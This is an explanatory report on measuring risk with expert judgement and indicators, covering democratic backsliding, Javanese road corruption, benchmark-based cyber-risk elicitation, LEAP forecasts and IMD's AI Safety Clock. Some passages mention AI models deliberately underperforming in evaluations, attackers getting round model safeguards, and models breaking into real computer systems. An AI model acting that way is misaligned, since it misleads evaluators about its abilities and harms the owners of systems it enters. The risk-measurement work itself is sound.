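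In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng checked whether facts that require little judgement show the same decline. They call a variable objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. Their main example is whether governing parties lose elections, since rulers ban opponents and control the media largely to avoid losing.

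They found that governing parties had lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, tried to get round it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An index of 12 objective indicators generally kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert indices fell slightly.

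The comparison with 1986 weights countries by population, so a few very large ones dominate it. A simple average across countries shows only a modest fall in democracy.

Little and Meng explain the gap with a simple model: the change in the average rating equals the real change plus any change in a bias that the experts share. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but they suggest several reasons why the bias may have grown. Phones and social media bring more abuses to light, so experts hear about more of them even if governments behave as before. Experts may have raised their standards. Those worried about American democracy may also have looked for similar trouble elsewhere. Mentions of democratic backsliding in *The New York Times* and in academic work rose much faster than the ratings fell. That fits a growing bias, though journalists and scholars would also write more about backsliding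 if the decline were real.

The rival explanation is that rulers now use subtler methods that hard indicators don't capture. Little and Meng answer that if rulers had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning elections more often and by larger margins.

Election results may not be sensitive enough to settle this. V-Dem's ratings fell clearly in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022. Even if the governing party's chance of losing had halved in all of them, from a third to a sixth, the rate of defeat across about 200 countries would have fallen by less than three percentage points. That is no more than the random variation expected in 200 elections. A steady rate of defeat is therefore good evidence against a sweeping global decline, but weak evidence about whether a few dozen countries have become less democratic. Little and Meng accept that some have, including Hungary and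 Venezuela.

### V-Dem tests its own experts

Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, which criticised the objective index. The index gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because it had data on only four indicators there, all of them easy to satisfy. Turkey scored highest in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had built the index to summarise global trends and that nobody should use it to score countries.

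That answer doesn't deal with the missing data. The index lacks at least a quarter of its indicators for 43 per cent of the yearly country records, and the gaps are more common where V-Dem's experts see democracy declining. If those experts are right, the index understates the decline. Counts also require some judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, and only 58 per cent on the least reliable question.

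Knutsen and colleagues also tested for what they call "bad-vibes bias", a general pessimism that lowers ratings. Such a bias should lower ratings nearly everywhere, but more than 100 countries showed no clear change between 2012 and 2022, and 11 improved. Ratings of free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while ratings of elections fell least. This uneven pattern is good evidence against a large general bias. It also narrows the dispute, because the experts and the counts roughly agree about elections and differ mainly on things that are hard to count.

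Two of the other tests are weaker. V-Dem's experts can revise their earlier ratings, so an expert who had become stricter might go back and lower past scores. Fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any score from 2019 onwards, and those who did showed no lean towards pessimism. But a stricter expert could also leave the old scores alone and apply the new standards only to recent years, which would create a false decline.

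The researchers also checked whether countries' yearly changes had become more alike, as they might if one mood affected every expert, and found that they had not. However, a bias that lowers every score equally would not make the changes more alike. If three countries' scores would have changed by −2, 0 and +2 points, and pessimism lowers each score by one point, the changes become −3, −1 and +1, which are just as far apart.

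Little and Meng replied that none of the tests directly targeted a shared bias that changes over time. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for one, with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Among the participants, 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country of expertise.

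To find out whether the first opinion caused the second, the researchers asked roughly half the experts for their view of the world first and the rest for their view of the country first. They also asked about the country's restaurants, which have no obvious connection with democracy. In the results, 0 means a substantial decline and 1 means a substantial improvement.

| Trend in the expert's country | Asked about the country first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
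|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Experts who were asked to think about the world first were significantly gloomier about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their judgment of their own subject separate from the global mood. The figures support that only weakly, because the interval for democracy includes −0.08, the effect found for restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a very mild treatment compared with years of reading about democratic decline, which both groups had presumably done.

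The study also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had already given V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, the change in ratings was higher by 0.09 of the full scale for those with the most optimistic view of the past decade's global trend than for those with the most pessimistic. Marquardt and colleagues consider this difference small, but the average decline in the same ratings was only 0.03. On a scale from 0 (most pessimistic) to 1 (most optimistic), the average expert's view of the global trend was 0.18, and a neutral view would be 0.5. If pessimism caused the whole difference in ratings, making every expert neutral would raise the average change by 0.09 × 0.32, or about 0.03, which would cancel the decline.

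Pessimism probably did not cause all of the average decline, since experts may judge the world partly by the country they know best. But the decline is so small that even a slight bias could explain it, whereas a slight bias could not explain the large falls in particular countries.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by using observable facts to predict three expert indices, and its results point to a similar conclusion. The predicted scores showed at most a modest overall decline in democracy, which began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested.

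### What villagers knew about their roads

Theft from a road project is easier to measure than democracy. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) covers 477 villages in East and Central Java that were building short roads of rock, sand and gravel through a national programme. A typical road cost about $8,800.

After each village finished its road, engineers dug ten square holes in it, 40 centimetres across, to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked about prices in neighbouring villages and asked workers what the project had paid them. The team built four test roads to learn how much material is lost in normal construction. The gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost averaged about 24 per cent. Interviewers separately asked 3,691 villagers how likely corruption in the project was, on a scale from "none" to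 "very high".

Villagers were only slightly more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing. Thirty-six per cent reported some likelihood of corruption or refused to answer, which Olken counted as suspicion because people seemed afraid to accuse officials. Where a tenth more money was missing, that share was only 0.3 percentage points higher. If the relationship is linear, suspicion would be only about three points more common in a village with the average amount missing than in one with none missing. Errors in measuring the roads do not explain the weak link, which became only slightly stronger when Olken split the core samples and price quotes in two and used one half to correct for errors in the other.

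People's reports of corruption depended more on who they were than on how much money was missing. Within a single village, where everyone was judging the same road, men and better-educated people reported more corruption, and people who lived near the project reported less. Ten per cent more schooling raised the probability of suspecting corruption by about 2 per cent, while 10 per cent more missing money raised it by 0.8 per cent.

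Villagers also grew more suspicious when officials inflated prices, but hardly more so when officials inflated quantities, which accounted for almost all the missing money. Villagers know what sand costs, but they can't easily tell how much of it is in a road. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately hidden the theft where villagers could not detect it.

Anyone who used the villagers' opinions to study the causes of corruption would have reached some wrong conclusions:

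| Comparison | Missing spending | Perceived corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most ethnically mixed village, compared with a uniform one | 0.73 standard deviations lower | 0.65 to 1 standard deviation higher |
| Villages sure of a government audit | About 0.3 standard deviations lower | Little change |
| Villages whose residents received invitations to monitoring meetings | No clear change | Higher in some analyses |

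The last two rows come from a randomised experiment. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) reported that auditing every project instead of 4 per cent of them cut missing spending by eight percentage points. A government that judged the audits by public opinion might have dropped them even though they reduced missing spending.

In the ethnically mixed villages, distrust may have led people to watch officials more closely, which left less opportunity to steal. Only 36 per cent of people there said they trusted their neighbours, compared with 52 per cent elsewhere, and attendance at meetings where officials had to account for the money was 22 per cent higher. The evidence is only suggestive, because Olken could not assign distrust at random. If this explanation is right, worry about a danger can reduce it, so a low count of harm does not prove that the worry was unfounded.

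### Tools for detecting a change in standards

Two villagers who suspect the same level of corruption may rate it differently, one as "high" and the other as "medium". To correct for this, Olken also asked everyone to rate the President of Indonesia. They were all judging the same person, so differences between their answers mostly reflected how each used the scale. The correction strengthened the link between suspicion and missing money, which was not statistically significant without it but was significant with it.

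V-Dem corrects for such differences statistically, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain. The model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then picks a category according to personal cut-off points. Suppose a country's true level of press freedom is 1.0 on a hidden scale. Mary starts calling the press "mostly" free at 1.2 and Bob at 0.8, so they give different answers even if both see the country perfectly. The probability that an expert chooses category *k* or lower is:

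F((*τ<sub>k</sub>* − *z*) / *σ*)

Here *z* is the true level, *τ<sub>k</sub>* is the expert's upper cut-off for category *k*, *σ* is the size of the expert's typical error, and F converts the result into a probability. The model estimates the cut-offs and errors from the pattern of ratings and gives less weight to experts with large errors.

The formula also shows why the model cannot detect a shift in everyone's standards. Only the difference between *τ<sub>k</sub>* and *z* matters, so if every expert raises every cut-off by 0.5, the ratings look exactly as if the country had declined by 0.5. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably could not correct for experts who all became stricter in the same years, so researchers need a fixed point from outside the ratings to detect such a shift.

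Anchoring vignettes are descriptions of invented cases that all experts rate. V-Dem (2018) explains that a vignette contains all the information an expert needs, so the ratings show how each expert understands the scale. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which asks experts to place political parties, uses invented parties in the same way (De la Cerda et al.). Both projects use vignettes to compare experts with one another, but repeating the same vignettes years later could also reveal a change in standards. If an invented country's average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.6 while a real country's fell from 3.0 to 2.4, stricter standards would account for about 0.4 of the real country's 0.6-point decline.

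Because vignettes supply all the facts, they would not detect a change in bias that arises because experts now hear about more of the abuses in real countries. For human rights, Little and Meng point to a model by the political scientist Christopher Fariss that allows standards to change over time. The model relies on some records that better monitoring does not affect, so its accuracy depends on how well those records are chosen.

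Researchers can also check whether standards have changed by having people rate the past again. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates too, going back to 1900. Suppose the original experts gave a country 3 in 2012 and their successors gave it 2 in 2022. If new experts rate both years at 2, the raters' standards probably changed and the country did not. Hindsight can distort this test, because people who know what happened later may see early signs of decline that nobody could have recognised at the time.

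LEAP has an advantage among surveys about AI because it asks the same people some questions more than once. But neither LEAP nor AI Impacts appears to have published ratings of fixed hypothetical cases or new ratings of past years, so if all their respondents changed their standards in the same way, the result could look like a change in risk.

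## Methods that combine expert judgement with indicators

V-Dem's vignettes are useful because every expert rates the same described case. Benchmark tasks can serve a similar purpose for AI risk. Researchers describe an imaginary model that can solve a certain task but nothing harder, and ask experts how likely a harmful event would be if criminals had it. The answers link a test result to a probability of harm. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has taken this idea furthest, using a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts called expert elicitation.

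### One step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot with cybersecurity specialists. They treated attacks by criminal groups on large companies as a chain, in which the expected loss in a year is:

groups × attempts per group × P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>3</sub> × damage per successful attack

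Each P is the chance that the attackers complete one stage, given that they completed the stages before it. The pilot covered only P<sub>2</sub>, the chance that the attackers produce and deploy their malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put this at 25 per cent for attackers without help from AI.

The researchers described the AI's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Cybench lists the fastest human team's time on each task, which is a good guide to how hard models find it. The researchers chose five tasks with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the specialists estimated P<sub>2</sub> assuming it was the hardest task the model could solve.

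The researchers invited twenty specialists and eleven accepted, but only seven were left at the end of the two-hour online workshop. The researchers then discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The specialists worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task. They first wrote an estimate alone, then discussed it with their group for five minutes and gave a revised figure. The procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The groups don't have to reach consensus, so the researchers average the remaining answers.

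The table gives average revised estimates, calculated from the published answers of the five people who responded on every task.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (3 people) | Group B (2 people) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (given to participants) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
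| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. They concluded that the models of early 2025, which could reliably solve tasks of up to about half an hour, raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model that had saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

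The average of 58 per cent in the last row is not close to any of the five answers, which were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, the average would have been about 51, so the result depends on who happened to stay to the end. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that competition tasks are isolated puzzles while real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

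Discussion widened the gap between the groups. On the four-hour task, their average estimates moved from 52 and 34 per cent to 58 and 33. One member of Group A went from 40 to 55 per cent after hearing from colleagues who had said 55 and 60. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. If everyone had met as one group, they might have settled on a narrow range, whether high or low, and appeared to agree.

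Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. That pressure cannot explain all the estimates, since the average dipped between the 42-minute task and the two-hour task. One specialist thought the two-hour task was more tedious than hard. The question was also ambiguous, and participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model solved the task once or every time.

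The specialists had to assume that the attackers could use the model's full abilities, for example by getting round its safeguards. If only half of the attackers could, the 58 per cent would fall to about 42 per cent, because the other half would stay at 25 per cent.

Later evidence gives some support to each group. In the biology trial, beginners with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks, as Group B's reasoning would predict. But in 2026 several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests, so at least some models that are good at puzzles can also cope with real networks. Those models were far stronger than those available during the pilot, and the break-ins do not show how much a model helps an unskilled criminal.

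### Modelling the whole chain

The pilot estimated one link in the chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the procedure to the whole chain and to any scenario that researchers can break into steps.

The team starts by choosing scenarios. Even fairly coarse lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small set that past attacks make plausible and adds a few new ones. It then splits each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of completing each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. It estimates every parameter as it would be without AI, using incident records and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities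 before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline figures, for which records exist, but much less so about estimates of what AI adds, for which there are no such records.

Each parameter that AI might change then gets an indicator, usually a benchmark whose tasks resemble that part of the attack. The benchmark must not be saturated, and its tasks must be rankable by difficulty. Unlike Cybench, most benchmarks don't record how long humans take to solve each task, so a language model ranks the tasks and specialists check the order.

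Experts then estimate the parameter at about five levels of capability. At each level, they imagine a model that solves a given task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. This definition removes one of the ambiguities in the pilot. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They first estimate alone, then discuss their reasoning while superforecasters ask questions, and then estimate again. The researchers spread the two rounds over a longer period to avoid tiring the experts.

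The method still takes a lot of work. For a scenario with 20 parameters and five levels, each expert gives 100 sets of four numbers twice, or 800 numbers in all. Murray and colleagues say that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question. To save effort, they leave out any probability that is already above 85 per cent without AI, because it could rise by a factor of less than 1.2.

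The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every parameter from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values along the chain, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible yearly losses. An official could then say, for example, "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 per cent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", and compare that with a limit set in advance.

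In each repetition, the computer takes all its values from the same expert. Suppose that an attack has three stages, and that one expert gives each stage a 70 per cent chance of success while another gives each 30 per cent. The first expert's overall chance of success is 34.3 per cent and the second's is 2.7 per cent, for an average of 18.5 per cent. Averaging the two experts at each stage first would give 50 per cent per stage, or 12.5 per cent overall. Taking one expert at a time accounts for the fact that someone who is alarmed about one stage tends to be alarmed about the others.

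The method probably understates rare, very large losses, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because the experts' ranges cover only uncertainty about the average case. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack would estimate $1 million.

If evaluators fail to get the best out of an AI model, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that rests on its scores will be too low. For example, if AI multiplies each of four parameters by 1.5 but poor testing puts the factor at 1.25, risk rises about fivefold while the risk model shows it rising only 2.4-fold. Murray and colleagues have not yet included the chance of such a testing fault in their risk model, but they expect it would outweigh any other uncertainty there.

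### What the cyber models found, and what critics say

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated yearly loss compared with no AI. A model that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, would raise it significantly further. AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success, and it did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage, and published them so that other specialists could identify specific points of disagreement.

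Nine human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed more about counts, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which a regulator would most want to know about.

Because human experts are scarce, the team also had a language model simulate a panel of cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its estimates of counts, and therefore of total risk, were lower. This gap widened at higher levels of capability. The model also gave its estimates with more certainty than the humans did. When the team used two different benchmarks to describe similar abilities, the simulated panel's answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

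That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because several characters played by one model share its training and may agree without being right. In the pilot's data, the simulated panel matched only one of the two human groups, so its apparent accuracy depends on which group it is compared with. Like Group B, the panel doubted that a model that saturates Cybench would be much use to criminals, because the benchmark contains only competition puzzles. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly notes that groups of human experts diverge, so even the human standard is uncertain, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of checking the estimates against real outcomes. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) concentrates on how to evaluate simulated panels before anyone relies on them. It cites an earlier study in which a language model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

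For biological weapons, the experts have less evidence to draw on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a cybersecurity panel can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws, while a biology panel has to imagine attacks that have never happened. It recommends including weapons specialists and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity experts, and training them all to give probabilities.

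Saturation limits the whole approach. Once a model can solve the hardest task the experts considered, every later model gets the same risk estimate, however much better it is. The experts' mapping from the pilot stops at five and a half hours, and Cybench has only four harder tasks. The researchers would then have to pick a new benchmark and repeat the elicitation. FrontierMath's hardest section lasted fourteen months before it saturated, and if cyber benchmarks last about as long, specialists would have to repeat a month's work roughly once a year. The new panel might also include different people with different standards. Smith's remedy for ageing survey questions would help here too. One panel could rate tasks from the old and new benchmarks side by side, so that the two scales can be joined.

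Harder puzzles would not settle the argument between Groups A and B, however. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues concluded that researchers should instead measure the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift studies. They later said they would like to register predictions before such studies begin. In one of their scenarios, the number of ransomware attacks of a certain type per criminal group rises substantially once models saturate BountyBench, and security companies should be able to notice the increase. But models would keep improving over the same period, so it would be hard to link a rise to any one level of ability.

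*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, statistical models that start from expert estimates and revise them as observations arrive, but says that researchers have barely explored them for AI. The pilot's figures show how the revision would work. An official who trusts Groups A and B equally would put the chance of success with the strongest model at 55 per cent, midway between Group A's 72 and Group B's 38. Suppose investigators then learn that four of ten attempts with such a model succeeded. That result is about nine times as likely if the true chance is 38 per cent as if it is 72. The official's confidence in Group B should rise from 50 to 90 per cent, and the combined estimate should fall to about 41.

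The same calculation can go badly wrong if the records are incomplete. Victims and investigators often never find out about failed attempts. If the official heard about only the four successes, every attempt would seem to have worked. Four successes in four attempts are about thirteen times as likely under Group A's figure as under Group B's, so the official would become more confident in the wrong group.

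### Weighting LEAP's scenarios

A much simpler method needs only forecasts that already exist. In the ninth wave of LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it is slow. Anyone who treats these as the only two possibilities can get an overall figure by weighting each forecast by the probability of its scenario. With a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress:

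0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If benchmark results, time horizons and other indicators then persuade the analyst to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent, the total becomes:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

The risk estimate has nearly doubled although no expert has changed a forecast. The same change in weight has a similar effect at the other dates that the panel considered:

| Catastrophe by | Rapid progress has a 20% chance | Rapid progress has a 60% chance |
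|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.26% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 3.6% | 6.8% |

The weights of 20 and 60 per cent are invented, because LEAP's first attempt to get a probability for each scenario produced answers that nobody can interpret.

Raising the weight on rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent takes a good deal of evidence. The odds rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2, so the new indicator results must be six times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. A result with a 60 per cent chance of appearing under rapid progress and a 10 per cent chance under slow progress would be enough.

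Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. If two benchmark records each seem to justify multiplying the odds of rapid progress by six, an analyst who treats them as independent would multiply the odds by 36 and reach a 90 per cent chance, which gives a total risk of 9.2 per cent. But a single improvement in language models may have produced both records, in which case the second adds almost no evidence. The rapid scenario also includes robots and other physical work, so results in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

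The medians don't strictly combine in this way either. The rule holds for one person's probabilities, but LEAP's two medians may come from different people, and the median weight might come from a third. In this invented panel of three, the medians match the figures above:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Own overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
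| Expert 2 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 5% | 4% | 4.9% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4.8% |

Combining the medians gives 3.6 per cent, but the median of the experts' overall estimates is 4.8. Combining the means is less accurate here, giving 7.4 per cent when the true mean is 4.2, because the expert who is most confident of rapid progress is also the least worried about it. LEAP could avoid the problem by asking each panelist for all three numbers, calculating that person's overall estimate, and then taking the median of those estimates.

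The calculation also omits the moderate scenario that LEAP's first wave described. If that scenario has a 50 per cent chance and a risk of 5 per cent, and rapid progress stays at 20 per cent, the total is 5.1 per cent instead of 3.6. Evidence that bears directly on danger, such as a safeguard that works or an AI system that escapes control, does not affect the result, because the calculation keeps the two conditional forecasts fixed. Unless the experts revise those forecasts, the total must stay between 2 and 10 per cent.

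Still, a reader can see every number and replace any of them. One can also be checked fairly soon, because it should be reasonably clear by the end of 2030 whether progress was rapid, although people may argue about borderline cases. If progress was rapid, a forecaster who had given that a 60 per cent chance would get a Brier score of 0.16, and one who had given it 20 per cent would get 0.64.

### The AI Safety Clock

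The AI Safety Clock, launched in September 2024 by IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, expresses the school's view of AI risk as a single time on a clock. It is modelled on the Doomsday Clock, which represents the danger of nuclear war as minutes to midnight. On IMD's clock, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" becomes dangerous to humanity.

According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the school follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through its own dashboard and combines this information with expert opinion. It judges AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (how much it can affect the physical world). It also considers laws and companies' safety policies, and says effective regulation could move the clock back. The page gives no weights for the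 dimensions and no rule for converting evidence into minutes.

IMD has set the clock five times. The record up to 2025 comes from IMD (2025), and IMD (2026) announced the latest change. The last column shows each move divided by the time since the previous setting.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of the reasons given | Minutes moved per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Starting point | – |
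| December 2024 | 26 | AI agents, open-source models, ties with defence companies | about 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap models such as DeepSeek's, looser US regulation | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents in large companies, AI weapons | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in everyday software, military use | 0.3 |

IMD's clock moved four minutes closer to midnight in September 2025, but that move covered almost seven months, so the clock had slowed down. IMD nonetheless called it the clock's biggest leap and took the first year's nine minutes as a sign that risk was rising at an accelerating pace. The clock slowed again afterwards. The slowdown could mean that danger is growing more slowly, that IMD now needs more to move the clock by the same amount, or that the steps get shorter because there is less room left before midnight. IMD has published nothing that would show which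 explanation is right.

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had begun to disclose similar incidents. In March, IMD had said that the next move might depend on whether fully autonomous agents start to operate continuously across organisations with little human oversight, but it gave no thresholds for the number of agents or the level of oversight. The last two gaps between settings were about seven and six months, so the unchanged setting in early September does not mean that IMD thought the break-ins unimportant.

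Michael Wade, the IMD professor who launched the clock, has described it in stronger terms than its method supports. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, an essay for *Time*, he wrote that the warning rested on "hard data", and that at 29 minutes to midnight the world was "about halfway there". That is true only if the scale starts at eleven o'clock. On a scale that starts at the previous midnight, the clock was 98 per cent of the way there.

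Projecting the clock forward is no more meaningful. It moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight around September 2028. If the remaining time instead shrank by the same proportion every 18 months, it would never get there. IMD says the clock is not a prediction, so neither projection can be used as evidence against it.

### How the weights decide the result

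The missing weights matter because any composite depends on its weights. Suppose series A is a survey rating of danger that never changes, and series B is a capability score that rises every year, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns combine A and B with different weights.

| Year | A (flat) | B (rising) | 80% A, 20% B | 50% A, 50% B | 20% A, 80% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 44 | 35 | 26 |
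| 2 | 50 | 30 | 46 | 40 | 34 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 49 | 47.5 | 46 |
| 4 | 50 | 65 | 53 | 57.5 | 62 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 58 | 70 | 82 |

From the same data, the composite rises by about a third, doubles or more than triples over the five years, depending only on the weights. A government that had promised to act once the figure reached 60 would act in year 4 with the weights that give the largest rise, in year 5 with equal weights, and not at all with the weights that give the smallest. Choosing the weights means judging whether the survey or the capability score is the better guide to danger, and a reader who sees only the composite cannot tell that anyone has made that judgement.

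Choosing a scale has the same effect. If B were a time horizon that doubled every year, its yearly gains would grow in hours but stay equal in doublings, so a composite based on hours would show the danger speeding up, while one based on doublings would show steady growth. A composite can also stay still while its parts change a lot. If regulation improved as fast as AI became more autonomous, the clock might not move, though the two changes call for different responses.

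Economists can test a composite such as the OECD's leading indices against past recessions, but IMD has no past cases of uncontrolled AI to test its clock against. More data on the clock's three dimensions would not solve this problem.

Even a future catastrophe would not show whether the clock had been right, because "eighteen minutes to midnight" does not specify an event, date or probability. A probability forecast of a defined event can be scored. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance gets a worse Brier score than one who gave it 60 per cent. IMD could say that 18 minutes had been a serious warning if a disaster struck next month, or that the clock was never meant to predict one if none came for fifty years.

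LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 and 2100 will also take decades to score. But LEAP asked for a 2030 forecast too, and the pace of progress, on which all the forecasts depend, should be fairly clear by then. IMD could do something similar while keeping its clock face. It could publish a separate rating for each dimension, state in advance what evidence would change each rating, and publish with every clock setting the probability that a defined event, such as an AI system disabling part of a power grid without human instruction, will happen within two years.
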